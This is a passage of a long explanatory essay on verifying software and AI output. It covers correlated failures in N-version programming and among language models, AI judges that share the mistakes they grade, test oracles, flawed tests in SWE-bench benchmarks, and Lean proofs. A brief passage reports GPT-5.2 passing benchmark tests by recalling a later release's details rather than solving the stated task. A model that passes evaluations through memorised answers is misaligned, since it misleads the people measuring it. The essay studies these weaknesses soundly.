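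The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million further random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already run several million. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 cases of joint failure.

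Some of the shared faults were mistakes in reasoning. The program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which some students did by calculating the angle at one of them. More than one student forgot that the points are in line if the angle is 180 degrees, as well as if it is 0 degrees. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in theory but not in a computer's limited-precision arithmetic. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake. Shared background didn't explain the pattern well, because the common faults they had analysed by then all involved programs from both universities.

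Voting still helped. The average group of three programs failed on 0.00004 of the cases, so it was more than ten times as reliable as the average single program. But if the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.000001. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were also less reliable than some of the single programs.

The experiment drew years of criticism, mainly from Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and from his former students. They said that the programming problem was small, that the testing was inadequate, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own later experiment, in which six programs contained 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of faults was identical.

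Around 1990 Knight and Leveson answered these points in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They noted that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. The later UCLA specification was 64 pages long and theirs was six, but the UCLA one prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less room to differ. They also argued that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. A NASA experiment in which one of the critics took part had also found that failures were not independent, using 20 programs developed by a method close to the one at UCLA.

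The reply is convincing on independence, but it can't show that the correlation would stay as high with a better process. Knight and Leveson said that showing this would take a controlled comparison, which nobody had run. All these experiments also used students and small programs. For verifiers, Knight and Leveson's most important remark is that if programmers commonly make an error, the people who write the tests are likely to make it too.

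### Language models that are wrong together

N-version programming was mostly limited to safety-critical work because writing several versions of a program was expensive. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with the idea again. Asking a second model to review the first one's work is just as cheap, so the correlation between models' errors now matters to many more people.

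Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used two public collections of model answers, one from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, covering 349 models, and one from Stanford's Helm project, covering 71. When both models were wrong on a Helm question, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

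More accurate models agreed more often. By the researchers' regression, two Helm models from different developers would share a wrong answer about 60% of the time if both had average accuracy, and about 74% of the time if both were one standard deviation above average. A shared developer added only 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, where a shared architecture added another 8. Choosing a reviewer from another company therefore removes only a small part of the overlap, and replacing both models with more accurate ones may increase it.

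Even models that err independently would give the same wrong answer more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Strong models may also agree more because the few questions they still get wrong have an especially plausible wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. That would be an example of Eckhardt and Lee's variation in difficulty, but knowing the cause doesn't help a user who needs a second opinion on such a question.

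*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates joint failure, where both models are wrong, from error agreement, where both give the same wrong answer. Which of these leads to a missed error depends on what the verifier does. If it solves the problem itself and compares results, it misses an error only when both answers are wrong in the same way, because two different wrong answers show up as a mismatch. If it only returns "pass" or "fail", being wrong about a bad output means passing it, so every joint failure is a false acceptance.

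Measurements from 2026 mostly confirm that errors overlap, though they use different tasks and different measures:

- **Questions that defeat every model.** *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 15 leading models on a mixed set of 480 questions. All 15 were wrong on 3.3% of them. A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs predicted 0.11%. The excess remained when the pool had only one model per developer. It rests on 16 questions, so a few faulty answer keys would change it noticeably.
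- **Rough numerical estimates.** For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated quantities that nobody would know exactly. Repeated answers from one model scattered independently around that model's own average. But the average errors of different models correlated at 0.64 to 0.67 by measures that limit the influence of extreme questions. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others.
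- **Forecasts.** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the correlation between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. The human figure comes from earlier research, so the questions were not the same.
- **An exception.** In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude's and Gemini's scores on 62 tasks were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12, while a group of weaker models correlated at 0.90. The scores measured how far a response departed from what the task asked for, which is not the same as a wrong answer.

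The numerical estimates come closest to the situation that Eckhardt and Lee described. Each repeated query to one model gives a fresh draw, and averaging the draws removes the scatter but leaves the error they all share. The 15-model result suggests something like the last column of the table above, where adding another model makes no difference on a small set of questions. The average correlation between pairs of models can be moderate even when such a set exists.

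### Judges that share the mistakes they grade

Correlated errors also distort grading. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each developer as a judge and used its answers as the answer key for the other models. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. Some judges especially overrated models from their own developer.

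Language models tend to rate their own outputs too highly, a bias called self-preference, so many researchers use a separate model as the judge. Kim and colleagues' result suggests that the bias can extend to the outputs of related models. The judges in this test contributed only their choices among fixed answers, so the result also shows that a judge can favour such outputs without recognising a model's style. In free text, a model may also favour familiar wording, which multiple-choice questions can't reveal.

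A judge with a different design might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with two "decision models", Jev from TypeSafe and Decider from Perplexity. A decision model reads an output and a list of grading criteria and returns only a probability for each permitted verdict, whereas an ordinary language model reasons in text before it decides. The researchers compared Jev and Decider with three inexpensive language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, on 5,003 judgments that people had also made.

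They then took each decision model's most confident wrong verdicts, twelve from each of seven sets of graded work. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong verdicts 96.0% of the time and Decider's 86.5% of the time. If the errors had been independent, these rates would have been 50.3% and 47.9%. This baseline already allows for a judge that is generally too harsh, because it uses the rate at which the same judge gave the same wrong verdict on other work with the same criterion and human grade. More expensive models from the three companies still repeated 94.8% and 79.8% of these verdicts, respectively.

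Because of the overlap, combining the two kinds of judge offered little improvement. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which a decision model settled the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to a language model. With the inexpensive models, the best such system was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even though they chose the confidence cut-off after seeing the results. Having the judges vote was not reliably more accurate than using the best one alone, either.

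"Wrong" here means different from the human grade. The human graders worked from each benchmark's original instructions, while the models read the researchers' shorter versions of the criteria. On essays by English learners, people gave one of the top two levels in 36% of cases, but Jev and the three language models did so in at most about 4%. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the graders followed conventions that the models' criteria did not state, though they call this explanation exploratory and it does not fit Decider. If they are right, part of the correlation comes from an omission in the rubric that all the judges read, and the omission would also affect a judge with a new design that used the same rubric.

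### Whether a better specification is the remedy

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) argues that most AI code review is circular. One model writes the code and another reviews it, often with no statement of what the code was for. Without that statement, the reviewer can only compare the code with itself. If both models come from the same family, they have also learned from much the same data, and Zietsman describes them as two samples from the same prior (starting assumptions) rather than two sources of evidence. Using a reviewer from another family reduces the correlation between their errors, but that reviewer still has no record of what the user intended.

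Zietsman's remedy is to write executable specifications first, which are concrete examples that a program can run. One example splits ten items into pages of five, numbered from 0, and requires page 1 to hold the last five. An automated run of all the examples determines whether the code behaves correctly, and AI reviewers look only at matters such as the code's overall structure.

Zietsman ran three small experiments, each using five functions with one planted bug apiece. AI reviewers examined every function five times without a specification. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, on every run. Of the five bugs that broke a professional convention, it always found three, found a fourth in four of five runs, and never found the fifth, a wrong method for estimating interest rates between two known points.

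The third experiment used more obscure conventions and four reviewers. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which each reviewer found the bug.

| What the function handles | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenAI's Codex | Google's Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the gas industry's day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
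| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In 19 of the 20 combinations of reviewer and bug, the reviewer found the bug either every time or never. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, *t* was close to 0 or 1 for each model, so running the same reviewer again added almost nothing. Using a reviewer from a different developer helped only sometimes. Codex found exactly the bugs that Claude found, while Gemini also caught the aircraft bug, which had swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. Claude had described the swapped times as the official rule in all five runs. Reviewers that run on models from the same developer can also differ, since Amazon Q, which runs on an Anthropic model, missed one bug that Claude always caught.

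The evidence does not support the claim that a reviewer from the same family adds nothing. Claude caught every textbook bug in code it had written, but Zietsman had planted those bugs. A model may easily spot an error someone else put into its code and still overlook one it made itself, and these experiments don't measure how often that happens. With *t* = 0.4 on 5% of outputs, a second run of the same model would still catch 60% of the errors the first run missed, and it would add nothing only where the model always fails. The small differences between families in Kim and colleagues' data also suggest that sharing a developer is a minor part of the problem.

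Executable specifications caught every planted bug in all three experiments, but Zietsman wrote them knowing where the bugs were and acknowledges that this gave the specifications an unfair advantage. An author without that knowledge would first have to be aware that a rule about diagnosis codes exists and think to include it.

In the second experiment, the short descriptions inside the functions at first accidentally stated the professional conventions, so the AI reviewer could compare the code with them. Zietsman noticed that these descriptions were themselves specifications and replaced them with neutral ones before the run reported above. A sentence of ordinary prose can therefore give a reviewer the missing criterion. Making the criterion executable ensures that the check runs the same way every time, which is useful when a later change might break the code, but it does not supply a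 criterion that nobody has written down.

Zietsman accepts that specifications have gaps, and separates defects where the author left out a case they could have specified from those where the specification describes the wrong system altogether. When the specification describes the wrong system, automated checking "confirms the wrong thing", and Zietsman recommends testing with users and watching how people use the product. For omitted cases, Zietsman recommends more disciplined specification, helped by AI tools that look for missing coverage. Results from Bond and colleagues' students suggest that this will help but leave many gaps, since even their better prompts recovered only some of the missing objectives.

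Having a model draft the specification could make those gaps harder to find. Zietsman cites early studies in which models turned tickets or regulations into executable examples, in one case saving developers up to a day per feature, and observes that people's work shifts from writing the examples to reviewing them. People who start from a finished list tend to miss what it leaves out, as the mechanics with the shortened fault tree did.

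## Tests whose expected answers come from outside

A test consists of an input and an expected answer, and the answer is usually harder to get. A computer can run a program on a million inputs in a few minutes, but someone or something has to supply the correct result for each one. Software researchers call this the oracle problem, which Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, describe as the challenge of telling a program's correct behaviour on a given input from behaviour that may be wrong. When no automated oracle is good enough, they write, the last resort is a person who knows the field's informal expectations and norms.

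With an outside source, testers don't have to guess at the cases a ticket leaves out, but the source can still mislead them. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay by a longtime teacher of the subject, treats oracles as heuristics, which help people make decisions but sometimes lead them to the wrong one.

### Where the answers can come from

A published standard settles many questions that a ticket leaves open. Suppose a coder gets a ticket for a function that checks ten-digit ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. In the standard, the last character is a check digit with a value from 0 to 10, and X stands for 10. A tester who takes "ten-digit" literally would expect the function to reject 0-8044-2957-X, which is valid under the standard. Some standards also have conformance suites, which are ready-made sets of inputs and expected results. Such a suite can catch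 a misreading that the coder and the tester share, but it can't check anything outside the standard, such as whether a customer who mistypes an ISBN gets a helpful message.

If a trusted program already does the same job, a tester can compare both programs' outputs on the same inputs, which is called differential testing. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes a large example, a benchmark that Meta released in May 2026. An AI agent gets the documentation and a compiled program that it can run but not read, and has to write a replacement. Another agent wrote the tests by probing the original, and each test had to pass on the original and fail on a dummy program.

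An existing program supplies an expected answer for every input, including those that nobody thought to specify. But its bugs and quirks become requirements for the new program. And if both programs contain the same mistake, as several programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did, comparing their outputs doesn't reveal it.

In metamorphic testing, the tester states how a change to the input should affect the output, and doesn't need to know the correct output for any input. For a function that returns the median of a list, shuffling the list must not change the result, and adding 10 to every number must raise the result by 10.

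Suppose the coder of a median function forgot to sort the list. Given 3, 9, 4, 8, the function averages the two numbers in the middle, 9 and 4, and returns 6.5. Given the same numbers in the order 9, 3, 8, 4, it returns 5.5. Order doesn't affect the median, so at least one result must be wrong, and the tester has found the bug without working out that the median is 6. Adding 10 to every number would not have revealed the bug, because the faulty result rises by 10, just as the correct median does.

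A function that mistakenly returns the mean instead of the median passes both checks on every list. To catch it, the tester could raise the largest number, which leaves the median of three or more numbers unchanged. Changing 1, 2, 9 to 1, 2, 90 raises the mean from 4 to 31, while the median stays at 2. The tester still has to think of that relation, and a test based on a false relation will reject correct code.

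Crash and memory-error detectors need even less knowledge. A program that crashes or reads memory it shouldn't is faulty for almost any purpose, so a tool can feed it random inputs and report these errors without a specification. This finds malformed inputs that nobody imagined, but not wrong answers that the program returns without an error. In one of Haeri and Ghelichi's examples, a function is supposed to keep a number between two limits. If a caller swaps the limits, passing 5 with a lower limit of 10 and an upper limit of 0, the function returns 10 without crashing.

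Held-out tests written by other people supply both the inputs and the expected answers. The producer never sees these tests, so it can't tailor the output to them. But the tests also reflect their writers' assumptions, which may have little to do with the task.

### One line in the tester's prompt

Haeri and Ghelichi measured how much outside criteria help a model that writes tests. For each small Python task, they prepared a ticket, a list of about five rules covering the full behaviour, a reference solution and a hidden test suite. One model wrote the function from the ticket alone. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote tests for it, and the first model used the failures to repair the function. The researchers used the hidden suite to judge whether the final version was correct.

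The two main conditions differed in one line of the tester's prompt. In the baseline, that line was an instruction to include invalid inputs, error conditions and boundary values. In the other condition, it contained the list of rules and an instruction to write one test per rule. Both testers wrote the same number of tests.

For the function with two limits, one rule required an error if the lower limit exceeded the upper one. The coding models never saw this rule, and all six of their drafts lacked the check. The baseline tests caught the bug in two drafts, and the tests based on the rules caught it in all six.

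Two coding models each wrote three drafts for each of eight core tasks, and 30 of the 48 drafts contained bugs. Haeri and Ghelichi also tried several other prompts on those 30. The table gives final correctness only for the conditions where they report it for these drafts.

| What the tester received | Bugs caught, out of 30 | Functions correct in the end |
|---|---|---|
| No tests at all | – | 38% |
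| The ticket | 0 | 38% |
| The ticket, with twice as many tests | 3 | 42% |
| The ticket, with a request to plan the tests first | 2 | – |
| The ticket, with advice to test edge cases (baseline) | 18 | 60% |
| The ticket, with random inputs and general properties | 28 | – |
| The ticket and the rules as a paragraph | 27 | – |
| The ticket and the rules as a list, one test each | 30 | 100% |

Asking the tester to plan first isolates the effect of structure. The tester broke the task into separate behaviours and tested each one, but without the rules it caught almost nothing. When given the same rules in an ordinary paragraph, it caught 27 bugs. Having the rules therefore mattered far more than organising the work. Turning the paragraph into a list helped the tester catch three more bugs, all in a function that splits a sum of money. The paragraph had included the relevant rule, but the tester's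 tests did not trigger these bugs.

Random inputs caught nearly as many bugs as the rules did, but the tests included some invented requirements. Two of the fifteen sets of properties rejected the reference solution for Roman numerals because they required an error for "IIII", which the researchers' rules allow.

In a larger comparison, Haeri and Ghelichi added a third coding model and let the baseline repair its code twice. The baseline finished with 62% of functions correct and the rules with 100%, whichever Claude model wrote the code. This gain of 38 percentage points is their headline result. On four tasks they had held back, the baseline got 25% and the rules got 61%. When a single model did all the work, the gain was 28 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex and 19 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

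Some of the gain came from better repairs. In the core experiment, the baseline's tests caught 18 bugs but led to only 11 complete fixes. In another task, the function had to format a duration as text, leaving out any unit with a value of zero. The baseline's tests didn't account for this rule and expected "1h 0m 0s" instead of "1h". None of the baseline's functions ended up correct, because the tests steered the repairs towards the wrong output.

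The 38-point difference varies, even for this kind of task. On 18 tasks whose tickets left something out, the rules improved the final result on nine and left it unchanged on the other nine. When the researchers repeated the core test through a different service, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught all 30 bugs without the rules, up from 18 in the earlier test. Claude Opus 4.8 caught half of the bugs without the rules and all of them with the rules.

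A more basic concern is that Haeri and Ghelichi wrote the tickets, the rules and the hidden suite, so a tester with the rules knew much of what the judge would check. They reply that the hidden suite is broader than the rules and that tests based on the rules sometimes missed bugs. For example, one rule for a function that cuts a list into chunks required a chunk size of at least 1. The tester tried 0, which already caused an error, but missed that −1 did not.

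This shows that the rules and the hidden suite differ, but not that a user would agree with either. For example, one task is to convert a positive integer into a spreadsheet column name, and the reference solution returns an empty string for 0. The baseline testers expected an error, and the researchers counted this as a false alarm, though many programmers would prefer the error.

### Answers that the researchers did not choose

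Haeri and Ghelichi therefore added six tasks with edge cases whose correct handling other people had already decided. Three follow published standards, for IPv4 internet addresses, colours on web pages and ten-digit ISBNs. The other three follow common conventions in software libraries, such as those for turning a title into a web address. Of the 34 drafts that ran, 29 contained bugs. Over three rounds of testing, the tests based on the rules caught every bug and the baseline caught 32%. Neither rejected any correct code, but only five drafts were correct.

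The researchers then generated eight baseline suites for each task and combined them. One suite caught 9 of the 29 bugs, two together caught 15, and all eight together caught 15. The 14 bugs they missed involved cases such as an IPv4 address with leading zeros, the capitals in "HTTPServer" and a duration without a unit.

In these six tasks, Haeri and Ghelichi still had to turn the standards and conventions into rules and write the reference solutions. For three more sets of tasks, they used existing software to check the outputs. The first set was eight functions from Python's standard library. They described these under neutral names because models could reproduce the functions almost perfectly when given their real names. The rules again restated the library's behaviour.

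| Software that supplied the answers | Bugs caught, baseline | Bugs caught, rules | Correct code rejected, baseline | Correct code rejected, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python's standard library | 83% | 100% | 68% | 0% |
| Two language-processing libraries | 40% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| A library for version numbers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The baseline testers made both kinds of error. On the language-processing tools, they wrote accurate tests that missed the difficult cases. On the version-number tools, they caught every bug only because their suites rejected everything, including both of the correct functions. For example, they assumed that an empty version number should cause an error, but the library returns it unchanged. On the standard library, another tester, told to exercise as many branches and paths in the code as possible, caught only 37% of the bugs. Running a line of code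 doesn't reveal an error unless the test also checks for the correct result.

These results resolve the concern that the researchers had chosen convenient answers, but they have the same weakness as differential testing. The library's treatment of an empty version number is right for anyone who needs a compatible replacement, while someone writing a new tool might reasonably want an error.

### Rules that a model derives from the ticket

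Haeri and Ghelichi tested whether a model could write the rules itself, which would make an outside source unnecessary. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each core ticket and asked for as many rules as they had written themselves. Tests based on the model's rules caught 47% of the bugs, while tests based on the human rules caught all of them. The model's rules caught none of the bugs in the Roman numeral function or the function with two limits. For the function with two limits, the model used one of its four rules on the harmless case where the limits are equal and never mentioned the case where they are reversed. The model's rules were accurate, but they mostly restated the tickets.

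A prompt that asked for error and boundary conditions fixed the earlier omissions and raised detection to 100%. But it also produced invented requirements, and the tests now rejected correct code in 33% of checks, up from none. For instance, one derived rule made Roman numerals case-sensitive, so a test treated "iv" as invalid, although the reference solution accepts it.

The researchers counted five rules that a person would have had to add or correct across the eight tasks. That is little to write, but the person must know how the function should behave in those five cases.

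Haeri and Ghelichi also tested flawed versions of their own rules. Without the rules about invalid input, the tests caught 6 bugs instead of 30, though the remaining tests were still accurate. Adding a wrong rule, under which a bug counted as correct behavior, made 15 of 87 tests wrong but did not reduce the number of bugs caught, because another rule still exposed that bug.

Outside rules also kept the code from influencing testers. In a separate check on 24 buggy drafts, the baseline tester caught 7 when it could not see the code and none when it could. With the rules, the tester caught all 24 whether or not it could see the code.

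The benefit disappears when the ticket leaves nothing important out. Haeri and Ghelichi found no bugs in 45 drafts for tasks that were difficult only because of their algorithms. On 24 problems from HumanEval+, which come with clear descriptions and an independent judging suite, 22 of the models' 360 drafts were wrong. Tests based on rules caught 13 of these, and the baseline caught 14. The experiments cover only small programs, so they don't show what happens when a specification runs to thousands of words.

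### From a long specification to a test suite

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI agents write test suites for whole applications. The researchers collected 165 open-source command-line programs and gave the agents a specification of each, with a median length of about 5,600 words. The agents had to write a complete test suite without seeing the program. To score the suites, the researchers made an average of 74 faulty copies of each program, where each copy broke one requirement. They discarded any test that failed on the original program, then counted how many faulty copies the remaining tests caught.

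That first step matters because a test that expects the wrong answer can seem good at catching faults. When Haeri and Ghelichi ran a similar count without that step, the baseline suites caught 141 of 147 planted faults and the suites based on rules caught 138. But some of the baseline tests expected the wrong answer, so they also failed on correct code.

In TestSuiteBench, Claude Opus 5 caught the most faulty copies (55.5%), followed by GPT-6 Astra (50.1%). The other four agents each caught less than 40%. The agents mostly understood the specifications, since 96.1% of Opus 5's tests passed on the original program. When the agents wrote programs from the specifications, Opus 5's passed about 92% of the reference tests and GPT-6 Astra's passed about 93%.

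Egashira and colleagues then let GPT-5.6 Sol run the original program while it wrote its tests, so it could get the right answer for any input it tried. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of faulty copies caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Chen and colleagues had found the reverse on small functions, where models picked good inputs but got the expected results wrong. In a large application, the agent has to choose among far more inputs, and having the right answers doesn't show it which ones to try.

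One specification, for instance, required a search command to accept several files. A faulty copy ignored every file after the first, and Sol's test missed the fault because it supplied only one. A test with a good input can still miss a fault if it checks the output too loosely. Another faulty copy produced a script for the wrong command shell, Zsh instead of Elvish. Opus 5's test requested the Elvish script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned certain commands, which was also true of the Zsh script.

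The combined test suites of three agents caught 59% of the faulty copies, compared with 54% for Opus 5's suite alone.

Real projects may be harder still. The researchers had an AI agent write the specifications from the reference tests and refine them until other agents could build and test the program. When Sol worked from the developers' documentation for 30 of the programs, it caught 4.0% of the faulty copies, compared with 25.5% when it used the researchers' specifications. On the other hand, planted faults may not resemble the ones programmers make, and some may be unusually hard to notice. Any bug in the original program also counts as correct behaviour.

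### When the outside tests are wrong

The main objection to outside tests is that they can be wrong too, and coding benchmarks provide a lot of evidence for this. SWE-bench and its successors give a model a real issue from an open-source project, usually a bug report, and the code as it was before the fix. They grade the model's patch with held-out tests, most of which the project's developers wrote or changed to confirm their own fix. Some of these tests fail on the original code and must pass once the patch is applied, and others check that the patch has not broken anything else.

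In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks, and it kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a second review of 138 of these that its o3 model did not consistently solve. Of the 138, 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of one particular solution, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the task had not mentioned. The share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower, because this review covered tasks that a strong model had trouble with.

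In one task, the model had to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function named *get_annotation*, which the developers had created for their own fix. The task description didn't mention that name, so a patch that solved the problem with a different function failed. In another task, the tests checked three bugs that the developers had fixed at once, but the description covered only one of them.

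Only the first of these is a fully invented requirement. Users of the diagram tool don't care what the function is called. The two extra bugs in the other task were real, and a good test suite for that project should catch them, but it is still unfair to mark a model down for not fixing bugs that its instructions didn't mention.

Haeri and Ghelichi's tickets also omit requirements that the tests enforce, so OpenAI's reviewers might well call the tickets underspecified. But Haeri and Ghelichi gave their coding models the test failures and a chance to repair the code. A hidden requirement can therefore be useful when a model can repair its code after failing the test, even though it can be misleading in a benchmark that only records a score.

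Held-out tests also stop being independent once a model has memorised the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called *edit_only*, which the task description did not specify. The model's reasoning referred to the release notes of a later version of the software, where that parameter appears. Tests with unstated requirements favour models that have memorised the original fix over models that only solve the stated problem.

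### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and adds written requirements to each description. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, and gives four main reasons:

- Overly strict tests enforce details that the prompt does not specify.
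- Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the tests enforce and that a solver could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- Misleading prompts point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews of those tasks followed. In one, AI agents could open the project's code, run tests and study how models had failed, so they could check whether nearby code or the project's conventions settled a detail that the prompt left open. After several investigations of each task, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

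In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each task. They formed their own judgment from the description, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the automated analysis. Further reviewers dealt with disagreements and uncertain cases. The engineers judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken.

The engineers were also more likely to find several flaws in one task. The reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the most common issue in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agent review. For the flaws the agents identified, the engineers' judgments overlapped in 74% of cases. OpenAI concludes that the agent review was conservative. The agents' access to the surrounding code may also have led them to excuse some gaps in the prompts, but the reviews differed in too many ways to isolate that effect. Both reviews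 covered only the 286 flagged tasks, so neither could find flaws in tasks the filter had not flagged.

OpenAI's own models compete on this benchmark, so it has an interest in blaming failures on the tasks, but other reviewers also found many flaws. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), whose team includes one of the benchmark's creators, repaired 391 tasks and removed 89 in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. Those 480 tasks make up 66% of the benchmark. That figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 247 of the 480 mainly had problems with the grading software or its environment. Unstated requirements were the main problem in 141 tasks, or 19% of the benchmark.

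In one of those tasks, the description specified the name of an application's folder as the fallback, which gave "Sample.app". The test required "Sample" because the reference solution removes the ".app" ending. Dan and colleagues added that detail to the description. They discarded tasks whose tests merely reflected how the developers had written their patches.

### How much strict tests distort the results

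A failed patch doesn't prove that a test is too strict, because the patch may be wrong. For stronger evidence, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) had two models from different companies compare each task's description with its tests, and flagged a task only if both judged that the tests would reject some reasonable solution. This method flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-Bench Pro. On Verified, the thirty best published systems solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

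Claude Opus 5.5, one of the two models, then loosened the test requirements that the descriptions had left open. The researchers reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour, and 61% passed the revised tests. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they also forced the model to loosen tests that neither model had flagged. Only 29% of the failed patches passed those.

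Strict tests therefore explain a good part of the failures on flagged tasks, but Aggarwal and Hu treat their figures as an upper bound. They inspected only a sample of the patches that passed, and some of the revised tests were too lenient. One accepted any absolute file path containing "pylint", so a wrong path such as */tmp/pylint* would pass.

Many benchmark tests were too loose. Aggarwal and Hu cite a study called SWE-ABS, in which additional tests rejected about 20% of the patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from the top thirty systems. *swe bench pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit that relied on Claude's analysis of 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. One task required a website to let people register without an email address, but both tests supplied one, so a patch could pass without implementing that requirement.

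The same audit found a test that required the wrong behaviour. The developers of the tool Flipt had written an "is not one of" operator that did the same thing as "is one of". They later corrected it, but the benchmark used tests from before the correction. One test checks whether 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4. The right answer is "true", but the test expects "false", so a model that implements the operator correctly fails.

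Existing solutions can also help locate gaps in a prompt. *TestJack* (2026) describes a system that writes new tests which the reference solution passes but models' accepted solutions fail. If the prompt does not state the requirement that a test checks, and most accepted solutions skip it, the system classes the requirement as ambiguous. It found at least one such requirement in 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark. Failing a test of an ambiguous requirement shows where the prompt needs clarifying, but does not establish that the solution is wrong. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants benchmark owners to publish audit results and the hidden requirements that their tests assume, so that readers can judge what a failed test means.

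## Proof checking and the choice of what to prove

Even a flawless test suite covers only the inputs somebody chose, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every input. A program called a proof checker can confirm that the proof has no gaps. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, the author writes a statement in a formal language and then a proof of it. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. An author who can't finish a step can type the placeholder *sorry*, but Lean records this as an extra assumption, so nobody can pass off the proof as complete.

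It makes no difference who wrote a proof if a proof checker accepts it. Alexeev and Mixon (2025), in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, describe how ChatGPT wrote them thousands of lines of "spaghetti code" with many missteps and convoluted arguments. In ordinary software this would be a reason for distrust, but Lean accepted the proof, so the argument is correct. The one remaining source of error they saw was that Lean might have verified a different statement from the one they had in mind.

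A proof checker keeps *V*, the set of outputs that the verifier passes, inside *S*, the set of outputs that meet the specification. *V* may be smaller than *S*, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point this out about their benchmark of open problems in the paper *FrontierMath Erdős*. But a proof does not rule out outputs that meet the specification and fail the purpose.

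### A sorted list with nothing in it

*The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how precisely programmers state what they want, describes a test that runs a sorting function on random lists of integers and checks that no element of the result is larger than the next. Someone could also state this property as a theorem and prove it.

A function that returns the empty list for every input satisfies the property, because an empty list has no neighbouring elements that could be out of order. The function passes all the random tests, and Lean would accept a very short proof that it meets the specification.

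The statement omits a second condition, that each element must occur equally often in the input and the result. If the condition required only that every number in one list occur somewhere in the other, a function that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 would satisfy both conditions. For integers, the two conditions together allow exactly one correct result, but for a list of customers sorted by surname they allow several when customers share a surname, because they don't determine which of them comes first.

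According to the essay, a complete formal specification of a messy real application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself.

### Formal specifications for 500 software issues

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can write such specifications for real projects. It attaches a formal specification to each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and uses three verification systems. Nagini checks Python code with declared types, and Velvet checks programs in a language built inside Lean. Both use an automatic solver for the logical work. In the third, Lean itself, an AI agent writes the proofs.

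One task is to fix a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib that cuts off part of a histogram. The repaired code has to compute the box that encloses a set of points. The specification requires every point to lie within the box and each of the four sides to touch a point. Without the second condition, an enormous box would pass, as the empty list did.

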